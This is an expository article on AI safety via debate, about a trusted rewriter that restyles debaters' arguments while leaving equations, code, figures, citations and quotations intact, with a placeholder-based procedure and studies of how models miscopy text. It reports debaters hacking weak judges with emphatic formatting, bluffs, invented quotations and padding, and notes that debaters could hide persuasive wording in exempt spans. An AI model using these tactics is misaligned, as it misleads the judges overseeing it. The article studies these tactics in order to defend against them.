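# Keeping formulas, code, numbers and quotations intact when a neutral rewriter restyles AI debate arguments

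## The neutral rewriter and the content it must not reword

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that the supervisor cannot settle alone. Two models argue for different answers in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, and the judge picks the answer that seems right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, framed it as a zero-sum game in which both agents see a question, state their answers and take turns making short statements, and each learns to maximise its own probability of winning. The method rests on their claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, strong play on both sides should favour the honest answer. AI researchers also use the word "debate" for methods in which several models discuss a question and then take a majority vote. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate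 Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, distinguish the two because only the version with a judge gives the models someone to persuade.

In the 2018 game, the agents could choose what to argue for. Many later experiments assign the answers, and "debater" here means a model that argues for an assigned answer and is rewarded when the judge picks it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. After three rounds, human judges chose correctly 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without help. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer with no opponent, and human judges chose correctly 78% of the time and model judges 54%.

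### What the reward pays for

The debater is rewarded according to the judge's verdict, so truth affects the reward only as far as it matters to the judge. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would learn to convince by exposing subtle flaws, and some evidence suggests that persuasive debaters need not mislead. When Khan and colleagues selected for more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debates, though less accurate in consultancy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates and also found that judges answered more accurately.

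But a judge's weaknesses offer an easier way to win, and a debater can learn to exploit them in training. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one model to both solve mathematics problems and criticize the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The judge stayed reliable for much longer than in training without a critic, as debate's proponents wanted. Still, the critic, which was limited to 150 words, began to use bold text and emphatic language. Against a judge that the researchers had deliberately weakened, it also used capitals, bluffs and invented quotations. In early runs with no word limit, it won on almost every problem by writing at great length. Kenton and colleagues think that hacking the judge, meaning winning through the judge's errors, is probably the default result of debate training unless some rule restricts the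 players.

Delivery also sways people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, the researchers had loaded one side's argument with jargon, extra length, fallacies or an early anchor, choosing the true side as often as the false one. Verdicts shifted 8.6 percentage points toward the loaded side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), though none of the four devices had a statistically significant effect alone. The overall shift probably overstates the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only loaded debates that had already swayed at least one of six model judges. Restyling also wouldn't remove the fallacies, since they are part of the argument.

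Layout alone can sway a model judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bullets and bold type. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing markdown, four of the five scored between 0.40 and 0.76. Better readability explains little of this preference, since two human annotators given 30 of the pairs chose markdown only 57% of the time. A weak model judge may also have little accuracy to lose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while most of the weaker models tested showed no comparable gain.

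### What the rewriter removes

One can tell the judge to ignore delivery, and the judging prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) includes an instruction of this sort. A neutral rewriter goes further by removing the delivery before the judge sees the argument. It is a trusted model that restates each argument in a plain house style, a fixed set of rules for wording and layout that applies to both debaters. It should remove bold type, capitals, boasts, padding and sneers while keeping claims, reasons and evidence.

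Nobody seems to have published a test of this arrangement in debate, but a similar one has been tested on consumer complaints. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, studied AI systems that decide what remedy a complainant gets, and found that they gave slightly more generous remedies to complaints written in an educated or well-off style. Priest had a model rewrite 18,000 complaints in a plain, neutral, polite and chronological style. For one of the deciding systems, GPT-4o-mini, this shrank the education gap by 94% and the social status gap by 87%, and the system stayed 99% as responsive to changes of fact. For another system, the same rewriting reversed two of the three gaps. At least one of two auditing models flagged a material change of fact in 6.5% of the rewritten texts, though both flagged one in only 0.2%. These results are encouraging for a neutral rewriter, but nobody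 had trained the complainants to get past it.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting both models' answers in a uniform style reduced self-preference, the tendency of model judges to favour their own answers, but did not remove it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced it by swapping two words for synonyms, then brought it back by having the judge paraphrase the rival answer into the judge's own style. They attribute this to the judge favouring the answer it already agrees with once no difference of style is left. Their paraphraser was the judge, not a third model, so the finding applies only loosely to a neutral rewriter. Still, it is a reason to expect that a judge reading uniform prose will sometimes rely on prior belief instead of the evidence.

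### Five kinds of protected span

A rewriter replaces words with others that mean the same. Some stretches of text have no equivalent wording, or the rewriter cannot be relied on to find it. A protected span is a stretch that the rewriter may not reword. The five kinds are equations, code, exact figures, citations and quotations.

The following debater's turn contains at least one span of each kind. The debater has to argue that a team should not keep last week's update to its web service. Everything in the turn except Little's law is invented.

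> The update plainly broke the service. Mean response time rose a staggering 2.5%, from 40.0 to 41.0 ms. By Little's law, L = λW, the backlog climbs in exact proportion. The release notes themselves admit that the new check "may add latency under heavy load", and Ortiz (2021, p. 14) proves that users notice such delays. The old line was perfect:
>
> `if n >= limit: flush()  # elegant, bulletproof, never fails`
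>
> No competent engineer would keep this update.

In Little's law, a standard result about queues, L is the average number of requests in the system, λ is the rate at which they arrive, and W is the average time each one spends there. The code line empties a buffer once the number of items in it, n, reaches a limit. The text after the # sign is a comment, which the computer ignores.

Each of these spans breaks under a rewording that a careful human editor might let through:

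| Kind | In the turn | Small rewording | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equation | L = λW | "L rises with W" | The proportion is gone. L = λW² would fit the new words equally well. |
| Code | `if n >= limit` | "when n exceeds the limit" | The original also empties the buffer when n equals the limit. |
| Exact figure | from 40.0 to 41.0 ms | "from 40 to 41 ms" | With figures rounded to whole milliseconds, the true rise could be anything from 0 to 2 ms. Before, it lay between 0.9 and 1.1 ms. |
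| Citation | Ortiz (2021, p. 14) | "a 2021 study" | The judge can no longer look up the claim. |
| Quotation | "may add latency under heavy load" | "adds latency under heavy load" | A possibility has become a fact, and the quotation marks enclose words that are not in the release notes. |

A reasonable-looking house style could produce the quotation error on its own. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) contains a neutralising prompt, written to strip clues of authorship from sentences in peer reviews. It bans emphatic adjectives, which would rightly remove "staggering", but it also bans modal hedges, which include "may". A second prompt, for a stricter pass, also bans numbered references, and its example turns advice to add some experiments into a flat statement that the experiments are missing. These rules make sense for hiding who wrote a review, but they would damage evidence if applied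 to a debate without exemptions.

### What counts as unchanged

To enforce "do not reword this", somebody has to decide what counts as the same. There are three workable standards.

The strictest standard is exact match, which requires the span that reaches the judge to equal the debater's span character for character. A rule that requires exact match is a pass-through rule. A program can check whether the rule was followed, so there is nothing to dispute. The rule also preserves every comment, odd variable name and stray space.

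The next standard compares canonical forms, where a canonical form is one standard way of writing content that can be written in several equivalent ways. A rewritten span s′ passes when c(s′) = c(s), where s is the original span and c is a program that converts a span into its canonical form. For code, c can be the parser, which turns source text into a tree of operations. Python's parser discards comments and most spacing, so the debater's line gives the same tree without its boast, while `if n > limit: flush()` gives a different one. For formulas, the test is algebraic equality, so W = L/λ can replace L = λW as long as λ is not zero. Computer algebra software can easily check this for polynomials, but no procedure can check it for every formula. A citation's canonical form is the record of its author, year, title and page, so a house style could print "Ortiz 2021: 14" without loss.

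Some researchers have accepted looser standards of preservation. Mahbub and Feng also restyled program code, and counted a new version as equivalent if it matched the original on all of the problem's test cases. A swap of > for >= would go undetected if no test case had n equal to the limit. The grading rubric in *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), which describes a large collection of mathematical web text for training models, counts mathematics as preserved if it appears as proper LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for formulas, with its meaning intact. The rubric also has a grade for "mostly preserved", which is good enough for training data but not for a debate whose outcome may depend on one symbol.

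A formula can also keep its structure but change its meaning. In *Assessing Large Language Models for Stabilizing Numerical Expressions in Scientific Software* (2026), models rewrote formulas so that computers would evaluate them more accurately. Between 82.5% and 88.4% of the rewrites preserved the formula's structure, but only 13% to 45.9% were equivalent to the original. That task is much harder than leaving a formula alone, but the result is still a good reason to have software, not the rewriter, check formulas against the originals.

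The third standard, for figures, is the same value within a stated tolerance. A rewritten figure x′ passes when |x′ − x| ≤ ε. This lets the house style put every time into one unit, so that 0.0410 s can replace 41.0 ms. With ε = 0.5 ms, however, 40.5 ms can replace both 40.0 ms and 41.0 ms, which removes the rise that the debaters are arguing about. Two figures that each move by ε can change the difference between them by 2ε, so the tolerance has to be far smaller than half the gap in dispute. A separate rule must preserve the number of significant digits, because "41 ms" has the same value as "41.0 ms" and passes even with ε = 0, although it implies a coarser measurement.

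Canonical form is the natural standard for code, citations and any equations that software can compare, with exact match as the fallback. Numbers can follow the tolerance rule when their units need converting, and should otherwise stay unchanged.

The rewriter must always leave quotations exactly as written. An equation can state the same relation in more than one notation, but a debater who quotes is claiming that the source contains these exact words, so replacing even one with a perfect synonym makes the claim false. Khan and colleagues gave their debaters a tool that marked a quotation as verified only if it directly matched the story, and the judge was instructed to trust no others. Changing one word could therefore make an honest debater's quotation lose its verified mark.

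The rewriter must also leave quotations of an opponent intact. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates between people in 2019 in which dishonest debaters exploited loose wording by claiming to have meant whatever suited them at the time. The debate rules later included a notation for referring to an exact piece of earlier text. If a rewriter paraphrased these references, a dishonest debater could again claim to have meant something else.

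### Reword or exempt

Suppose the rewriter applies its house style to the example and passes every protected span through untouched. The judge might read this:

> After the update, mean response time rose 2.5%, from 40.0 to 41.0 ms. By Little's law, L = λW, the backlog grows in proportion. According to the release notes, the new check "may add latency under heavy load". Ortiz (2021, p. 14) reports that users notice such delays. The earlier line was:
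>
> `if n >= limit: flush()  # elegant, bulletproof, never fails`
>
> The team should not keep the update.

The rewriter removed "staggering" and the mention of the competent engineer. It kept "Elegant, bulletproof, never fails", which is the same kind of boast, because that phrase is inside the code span. It also kept the rise as a percentage, though "1.0 ms" alone would have been just as accurate and might have sounded smaller. It changed "proves" to "reports", which is a judgement call even outside the protected spans, because Priest's instructions were to preserve the strength and certainty of every claim, and "proves" may well be part of the claim.

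A rewriter that rewords a protected span may attribute to a debater an equation, figure or quotation that the debater never gave, and a judge who sees only the rewritten text cannot tell who made the error. If the rewriter leaves the span unchanged, any persuasive wording in it reaches the judge, perhaps with extra credit because a trusted model let it stand. Debaters, who are rewarded for winning, then have a reason to put their persuasive wording in the exempt spans. For code, a canonical form partly solves the problem, because comments can be removed without changing what the computer runs. A quotation has no part that can be removed as safely, so if its wording is loaded, the rewriter must either keep that wording or leave out the quotation.

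## How language models alter text they were told to copy

The simplest way to protect spans is to tell the rewriter in its prompt that every protected span must reach the judge unchanged. The rewriter will usually comply, but the prompt doesn't guarantee it, because a language model has no separate operation for copying. It produces a quotation the same way it produces any other text, one token at a time. A token is a short chunk of text, such as a word, a piece of a word or a few digits.

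### Why a copy can go wrong

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, with higher logits meaning higher probabilities. The software running the model then either picks the top token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities. Because the debater's text is part of the model's input, the correct next token usually scores far above the rest. But an exact copy requires the software to pick the correct token at every step, and occasionally it picks a plausible alternative instead.

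Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, measured how close these contests are. They define the source margin as the logit of the next token in the source, minus the highest logit among all other tokens:

Δ = o[x] − max o[v], taken over every token v other than x

Here x is the next source token and o[x] is its logit. Under greedy decoding, the model copies x if the margin Δ is positive and writes something else if it is negative. Under random sampling at temperature 1, x is e^Δ times as probable as its strongest rival. The odds are about 148 to 1 for a margin of 5 but only about 1.2 to 1 for a margin of 0.2, so the model can still miscopy a token with a positive margin.

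Zhang and colleagues plotted the margins of Qwen3-8B, a small model whose parameters anyone can download. Most correctly copied tokens had large positive margins, and the errors clustered around zero. When an error fell in the middle of a span, the model had typically scored the correct token slightly too low and written a more likely one instead. At the end of a span, it often scored the next source token slightly above stopping, so it copied text that nobody had requested.

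They also traced two failures token by token. In the first, the model was copying a random key and wrote a lower-case p for a capital P at the one point where the margin dipped just below zero. The surrounding characters were all correct. In the second, the model was asked to extract a full laboratory procedure from a scientific article but stopped after the first sentence, where the margin again turned negative. Either error would be a problem in a debate, because a reader will hardly notice one wrong character in a formula, and a quotation that ends a sentence early still looks complete, even if the missing sentence held the qualification.

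A fixed adjustment to the source token's score can't correct both drift and overrun, because correcting drift means raising the score and correcting overrun means lowering it. When Zhang and colleagues added 1 to every margin, average exact match on their three realistic tasks rose only from 58% to 59%. Constrained decoding, which steers token choice as the model writes, reached 73% with a small trained add-on that distinguishes the two cases.

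A restyling prompt probably narrows the margins further, because the rewriter is replacing words all around the protected span. If the house style favours flat statements, "adds latency" also becomes more likely relative to "may add latency". This is a guess, since Zhang and colleagues measured margins only during plain copying.

### Copy rates for prose, code and contracts

The same researchers built a benchmark with four tasks. In the contract task, the model extracts legal clauses from company filings and returns them in JSON, a structured data format. In the literature task, it returns a passage from a scientific article, given the passage's opening words. In the code task, it briefly explains a block of Python and then reproduces it. In the last task, it copies a long random key. An answer counts only if it matches the target exactly, ignoring blank lines and surrounding spaces. For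 code, other spacing differences are ignored too. The table gives the percentage of exact matches for models without the add-on.

| Model | Contract | Literature | Code | Random key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7 | 68.3 | 54.2 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 19.2 | 41.4 | 96.1 | 42.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.3 | 80.0 | 65.5 | 81.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 41.8 | 80.0 | 90.8 | 78.4 |
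| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.0 | 77.2 | 97.4 | 99.2 |

Most of these models are small, and a rewriter would probably be larger, so the results for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the one large model, are the most informative. It copied random keys and code almost perfectly but failed on 33 of the 145 literature passages, the test material most like a debater's quotation. A model that can reproduce a long random key can presumably reproduce a sentence, so much of the difficulty is probably in deciding where the passage ends. Prose passages often lack an end marker like the closing bracket of a code block. A debater's quotation has quotation marks, which should make the rewriter's task easier than this one.

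The contract scores probably understate how well the models can copy. After fine-tuning (further training on examples of a task), the three smallest models scored between 90% and 99% on contracts. They seem unlikely to have learned to copy from only 658 training examples. More likely, they learned which clauses to copy, where to start and stop, and what format to use.

The wording of the instruction also affects scores. One paraphrase of the prompt cut Qwen3-8B's score on literature from 77% to 56%, and a paraphrase of the code prompt raised its score from 80% to 90%. Anyone who relies on a prompt to protect spans therefore has to test that exact prompt and retest it after each edit.

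### Repeated patterns

Stronger models also fail at copying, although on more unusual text. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (June 2026), Wen, Zhang and colleagues tested five of the leading models at the time: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus. In one task, the models had to copy strings of two symbols, between 128 and 4,095 units long. In the other, they had to turn a comma-separated list of 200, 300, 400 or 500 measurements into a Python list, with 50 lists of each length. Every model failed on a substantial fraction of the inputs. Accuracy fell as the inputs grew longer, often to well below 50%, even though every input fitted easily into the models' context windows.

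The researchers had chosen strings full of repetition. The measurements, for instance, came from simulated waves that repeated every 2 to 10 values. The researchers reasoned that a model can copy by position or by context. A model copying by position looks up the 500th token of the source to write the 500th token of the copy. A model copying by context searches the source for the last few tokens it wrote, then writes whatever comes next there. Copying by context fails when the same sequence occurs in several places.

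Wen and colleagues conjecture that models use a mixture of the two methods. To test the role of repetition, they built strings of 1,000 letters by repeating a short block and then changing letters at random. The more blocks they left intact, the less accurately all three models in this test copied the string. They also proved that a transformer, the standard design for language models, needs only two layers to copy two-symbol strings by position, up to a length that depends on the size of its parameters. They conclude that training steers models away from copying by position, even though the design permits it.

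Models copy much more accurately when the text isn't repetitive. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters, with 50 trials for each length and type of string. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly, but on long runs of a single letter they stopped too early or failed to stop. Given 300 copies of the letter b, Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters. It also returned 112 empty answers, none of them for random strings. Both teams ran some of the models with little or no reasoning before the answer, so the results may understate how well those models copy when they reason more.

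Debaters are unlikely to need 300 copies of one letter, but they do produce tables of similar readings, matrices full of zeros, and program logs in which every line begins the same way. In the web service example, the figures "40.0" and "41.0" differ by one digit and appear in similar text. If a longer argument mentioned each figure ten times, a rewriter that copied by context could write the wrong one. The mistake would be hard to detect because both figures belong in the argument.

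### Numbers

Another reason numbers are hard to copy is that a wrong digit is usually as plausible as the right one, and the digits that follow don't help the model return to the original number. In ordinary prose, grammar and meaning limit what the next word can be, so the surrounding text helps keep the copy correct.

In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open-weight models to write Python code that exactly reproduced lists of long decimals such as 56745205.12641613782888039275. They ran two batches of prompts, each with 1,100 runs per list length. With 100 numbers, 44% of the runs in the first batch and 39% in the second were perfect. With 300 or 500 numbers, none were. The average share of numbers that appeared correctly in the code fell from 63% with 100 numbers to 16% with 300 and 7% with 500.

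The averages combine very different results from individual models. At 100 numbers, gpt-oss-120b was perfect in every run, while six of the 11 models never produced a perfect run. At 500 numbers, even gpt-oss-120b reproduced only 36% on average, and no run contained more than 271 of the 500. Haque and colleagues suspect that a limit on output length explains part of this, because the best runs all stopped at roughly the same point. A limit cannot be the whole explanation, because more than half of the runs at 500 numbers contained no correct numbers. The length of these lists also makes the test harder than copying a debate turn, which might contain five or ten figures.

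Splitting numbers into tokens adds to the risk. The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, often breaks one number into several pieces, and the model has to copy every piece correctly. A tokenizer that takes digits in groups of up to three would split the decimal above into 11 tokens: three for the digits before the point, one for the point and seven for the digits after it. A list of 100 such numbers would have 1,100 tokens, not counting the commas. If each token independently had a 99.99% chance of being copied correctly, the whole list would be correct about 90% of the time, and a list of 500 about 58% of the time. Haque and colleagues saw a much steeper fall, so accuracy per number must have dropped as the lists grew.

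Tokenization also hides individual characters from the model. Guo and colleagues describe an OpenAI tokenizer that turns 300 b's into 75 identical tokens of four letters each, and 302 b's into the same 75 tokens followed by one token of two letters. The string's length shows only in the number of identical tokens and the shorter one at the end. A long row of zeros in a figure could plausibly cause the same difficulty. With a short figure such as "41.0 ms", the likelier problem is that a rewriter told to write plainly may drop the zero, because "41 ms" is a natural way to write it.

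### Copying in the middle of a larger edit

The tests so far consisted mostly or entirely of copying. A rewriter has to change most of a text and leave a few stretches alone, which is closer to translating a text that contains a web address or a phone number. In *Do Not Change Me*, Wisniewski, Pokrywka and Rostek (2025) tested whether eight translation systems leave such items unchanged. They generated 36,000 sentences in English, German, Polish and Ukrainian, each containing an item from one of nine categories: email addresses, web addresses, phone numbers, emojis, social media handles, internet protocol (IP) addresses, bank account numbers, book numbers (ISBNs) and codes that mix letters with digits. Each system translated every sentence into the other three languages, and a program checked whether the translation reproduced the item character for character.

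EuroLLM 9B, a language model trained partly on translations, preserved the most, averaging 95.9% across the categories. Google Translate preserved 93.3%, and the weakest system, OPUS, preserved 45.7%. Five of the systems lost almost every emoji because their tokenizers could not represent them. This lowers their averages but matters little for debate. Codes that mix letters with digits are more relevant because they resemble variable names and version numbers, and no system preserved more than 88.5% of them. The sentences averaged only about 19 words and punctuation marks, so length cannot explain the errors.

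Wisniewski and colleagues left out ordinary numbers and dates because a correct translation may have to change them. For example, 1,000.00 in English becomes 1.000,00 in German. The exclusion was sensible for a test of translation, but the results do not cover the exact figures that debaters use most. The same difficulty arises within one language when a house style has a rule for decimal places or units.

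*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, the largest test of document editing. It uses real documents from 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. The researchers gave each edit an inverse so that they didn't have to write a correct answer for every task. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense and then, in a new session, merge the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original document. Each test chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, and a program written for the domain scored the result against the original on a scale from 0 to 100.

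All 19 models lost content. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 14.7 |
| GPT 5 Nano | 30.3 | 10.0 |

Python was the only domain in which most models (17 of 19) still scored at least 98 after 20 edits, the level that Laban and colleagues treat as ready for use. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. The Python result fits the stronger models' high code scores in the copying benchmark, and it suggests that a rewriter is less likely to damage code than quotations. Long lists of numbers inside code are an exception, as the transcription test showed.

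The researchers gave four GPT models tools to read files, write files and run code, so that a model could change one line without retyping the rest. After 20 edits, all four scored lower with the tools than without them, by about 6 points on average. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without. The setup was basic, and the models often wrote out whole files anyway. GPT 4.1 ran code for only 10% of its edits and GPT 5.4 for 45%. The result is therefore weak evidence about systems in which software is forced to do the copying, but it does show that a model won't necessarily use a safer method when it has one.

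The scores after 20 edits mostly don't carry over to a single restyling pass. A rewriter restyles each turn once, and as long as it always starts from the debater's own words, losses cannot build up from one round to the next. The scores after two edits are more relevant, but they still reflect two passes. If each pass lost the same proportion, the three best models in the table kept about 97% to 98% of the content per pass.

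Even that is probably too pessimistic for restyling. The edits in DELEGATE-52 often reorganised the whole document, and a separate analysis of GPT 5.2 found that splitting, merging and classifying did more damage than local changes to the wording. The documents were also longer than most debate turns, at roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, and came with 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but irrelevant material. When Laban and colleagues varied document length, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 after two edits on 1,000-token documents and 90.1 on 10,000-token documents.

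The scores are too lenient in one respect, though. The scoring programs compare something like canonical forms, so they treat 200 grams of butter in a recipe as the same as 0.2 kilograms. That is reasonable for a recipe, but such a program could miss a change in the wording of a quotation.

*WordEval* (November 2026) tests newer models on edits to Microsoft Word files. Claude Opus 5 failed 83 of its cases, and in 59 of those it produced a valid file with a wrong result. Most often the requested object had the wrong setting or structure. Only five of the 59 involved a change that was in the wrong place or that nobody had requested, and another four had wrong content. If the same holds for restyling, damage to text outside the requested edit now accounts for few of the errors, at least for this model. Equations remained a weak point. Seven of the 59 files lacked a required element, usually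 an equation's delimiters or the contents of a matrix that the model had inserted with empty placeholders. Two other new models often returned nothing that could be judged. Gemini 3.8 Flash submitted no document in 41.7% of its cases, and GPT-5.6 submitted either nothing or an unusable file in 18.4%.

### How small error rates add up

Even if each span has a 99% chance of surviving, the rewriter could still alter at least one, because a debate contains many spans. The web service turn has seven: one equation, one line of code, three figures, one citation and one quotation. Two debaters who each wrote three such turns would produce 42. If each span survives with probability q, independently of the others, all N spans survive with probability q^N.

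| Survival per span | All 10 survive | All 40 survive | All 100 survive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99% |

If a rewriter copies 99% of spans correctly, a third of debates with 40 spans would reach the judge with at least one span altered. At 99.9%, one debate in 25 would. To keep 99% of such debates intact, the rewriter could alter only about one span in 4,000. A trial with 50 or 100 copies per condition, typical of the studies above, is far too small to show that a model meets this standard, even if the model makes no mistakes.

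The formula assumes that errors are independent, and often they aren't. In Haque and colleagues' results for lists of 100 numbers, llama3.3-70b and llama3.2-3b reproduced 99.67% and 99.69% of the numbers on average. Independent errors would have left about 72% and 73% of their lists perfect, but the actual figures were 66.5% and 94.5%. The larger model typically lost about one number in each faulty list, while the smaller one had only a few faulty lists but lost five or six numbers in each.

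Laban and colleagues also found that most round trips did little harm, and that about 80% of the total loss came from rare ones in which a document lost 10 points or more. After the first round trip, only 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents had lost that much. If a rewriter's errors are concentrated in this way, more debates will be left undamaged than one would expect from the table, but the damaged ones will contain several altered spans each. Anyone testing a rewriter should therefore count the damaged debates and the altered spans in each, because neither number can be worked out from the average survival rate.

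## Locking protected spans before the rewrite and restoring them afterwards

Before the rewrite, a program can replace each protected span in the debater's turn with a unique token called a placeholder. The rewriter restyles the remaining words, and the program then swaps the original spans back in. Because the program copies the spans, the rewriter's copying errors can damage only the placeholders, which are short and easy to check. Translation systems already protect formulas, formatting tags and personal data this way, and nearly all the evidence on this method comes from them.

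### The pass-through procedure

1. Detect every protected span in the turn, and record its type and its exact start and end.
2. Store each span character for character in a table, together with a fingerprint of the whole turn.
3. Substitute a placeholder for each span. Then reverse the substitution as a test, which must reproduce the debater's turn exactly.
4. Rewrite the masked turn in the house style, keeping the placeholders.
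5. Check that every placeholder in the table appears exactly once in the rewrite, and that the rewrite contains no others.
6. Restore the spans from the table.
7. Compare the result with the original. Run the detector again and check that it finds the same spans as before, with none missing, changed or added.
8. If step 5 or 7 fails, retry with a list of the errors. After a set number of failures, fall back to the debater's unrewritten text.

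The fingerprint in step 2 is a short code computed from a text. In practice, changing even one character of the text changes the code. *SEATauBench* (2026), a project that translates tests for AI agents into Southeast Asian languages, stores fingerprints of its source files so that people can later regenerate a translation and compare it with its input. In a debate, fingerprints would let anyone confirm which version of a turn the rewriter received.

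In the web service example, the detector should find seven spans. After step 3, the rewriter receives this:

> The update plainly broke the service. Mean response time rose a staggering {FIGURE-1}, from {FIGURE-2} to {FIGURE-3}. By Little's law, {EQUATION-1}, the backlog climbs in exact proportion. The release notes themselves admit that the new check {QUOTE-1}, and {CITATION-1} proves that users notice such delays. The old line was perfect:
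>
> {CODE-1}
>
> No competent engineer would keep this update.

A good rewrite looks like this:

> After the update, mean response time rose {FIGURE-1}, from {FIGURE-2} to {FIGURE-3}. By Little's law, {EQUATION-1}, the backlog grows in proportion. According to the release notes, the new check {QUOTE-1}. {CITATION-1} reports that users notice such delays. The earlier line was:
>
> {CODE-1}
>
> The team should not keep the update.

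Each placeholder appears once, so the program restores the spans, including the boast in the code comment.

Suppose the rewriter had instead dropped the percentage as redundant and written "mean response time rose from {FIGURE-2} to {FIGURE-3}". A reader would notice nothing wrong, so a program has to count the placeholders. *From Tool Use to Technological Agency* (2026), which is about teaching translation software, gives a similar invented example. The English "Delete {count} files?" becomes a fluent Catalan question about deleting the selected files, without the number. The placeholder check in LoopCAT, the tool the paper describes, flagged the omission.

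Some systems repair such an omission without a retry. In Hanneman and Dinu's experiments (*How Should Markup Tags Be Translated?*, 2020), the software added any missing placeholder to the end of the output. That would be a bad rule for a debate, because an equation would end up next to whatever claim came last and the count in step 5 would still pass. Retrying is safer. In *LaTeXTrans* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a validator model sends each faulty passage back to the translating model with an error report.

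Placeholders may also come back altered. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, had two small language models write summaries and reply letters from documents in which placeholders such as `[PERSON_1]` replaced personal data. In 760 English answers, the models altered 65 placeholders, and the software recognised and restored all of them. The one recorded failure turned out to be a scoring error. One model also invented 21 placeholders that stood for nothing. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how often a rewriter would keep every placeholder exactly once, because a summary may leave one out without being wrong.

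The damage from an alteration depends on the restoring program. In another of Beskorovainyi's tests, models altered 101 tags of a more elaborate format, and a strict parser lost 99 of them. A tolerant parser, which needed only the type and number, restored them. *PromptGraph* (2026), which removes private data from prompts, takes the strict approach and restores a placeholder only if its identifier is in the stored table and it passes further consistency checks. The restoring program in a debate can be strict too, since a retry takes only one more call to the rewriter. It could reasonably make an exception for a dropped bracket when the rest of the placeholder matches a single entry.

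Every protected span needs its own placeholder, even if another span has the same text. An early version of Beskorovainyi's software gave people with the same surname one placeholder, which merged a landlord and a tenant into one party. In a debate, "40.0 ms" might be the mean response time in one sentence and a competitor's in the next. Each placeholder should also contain a random string that doesn't occur in the turn, in case a debater writes something like {FIGURE-1}. The examples here omit the string for readability.

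The fallback in step 8 protects the evidence but sacrifices neutrality. If it applies to only one debater, the judge compares a plain turn with a styled one, and debaters have a reason to write turns that the rewriter can't process. Falling back one sentence at a time would limit the harm.

### Finding the spans

The procedure protects only the spans found in step 1. Three obvious ways to find them are a parser, which reads text by the grammar of a format such as markdown or LaTeX; regular expressions, which are search patterns such as "digits followed by a unit"; and tags that the debater supplies. Each can miss a span or wrongly mark ordinary prose as protected.

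| Method | A span it misses | Prose it wrongly claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parser | n >= limit, typed in a sentence without code marks | `disastrous`, typed between code marks |
| Regular expressions | "two and a half per cent" | the scare quotes in: these so-called "engineers" |
| Debater's tags | a figure that the debater forgot to tag | "plainly broke the service", tagged as a quotation |

A parser needs a default for structures it doesn't recognise. *LaTeXMT* (Hoy, Frontull and Moser, 2025) describes a translator for LaTeX documents that treats the contents of an unknown environment (a marked-off block) as prose, and leaves an unknown macro (a command) and everything inside it alone. Both defaults are sensible, but both can fail. The translator didn't recognise `longtable`, an environment for tables, so it tried to translate one, and the output didn't compile. An ordinary sentence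 inside an unknown macro is left untranslated. Zhu and colleagues supplement a fixed list by using a language model to decide whether each environment needs translating. This handles new cases, but the model can also make mistakes.

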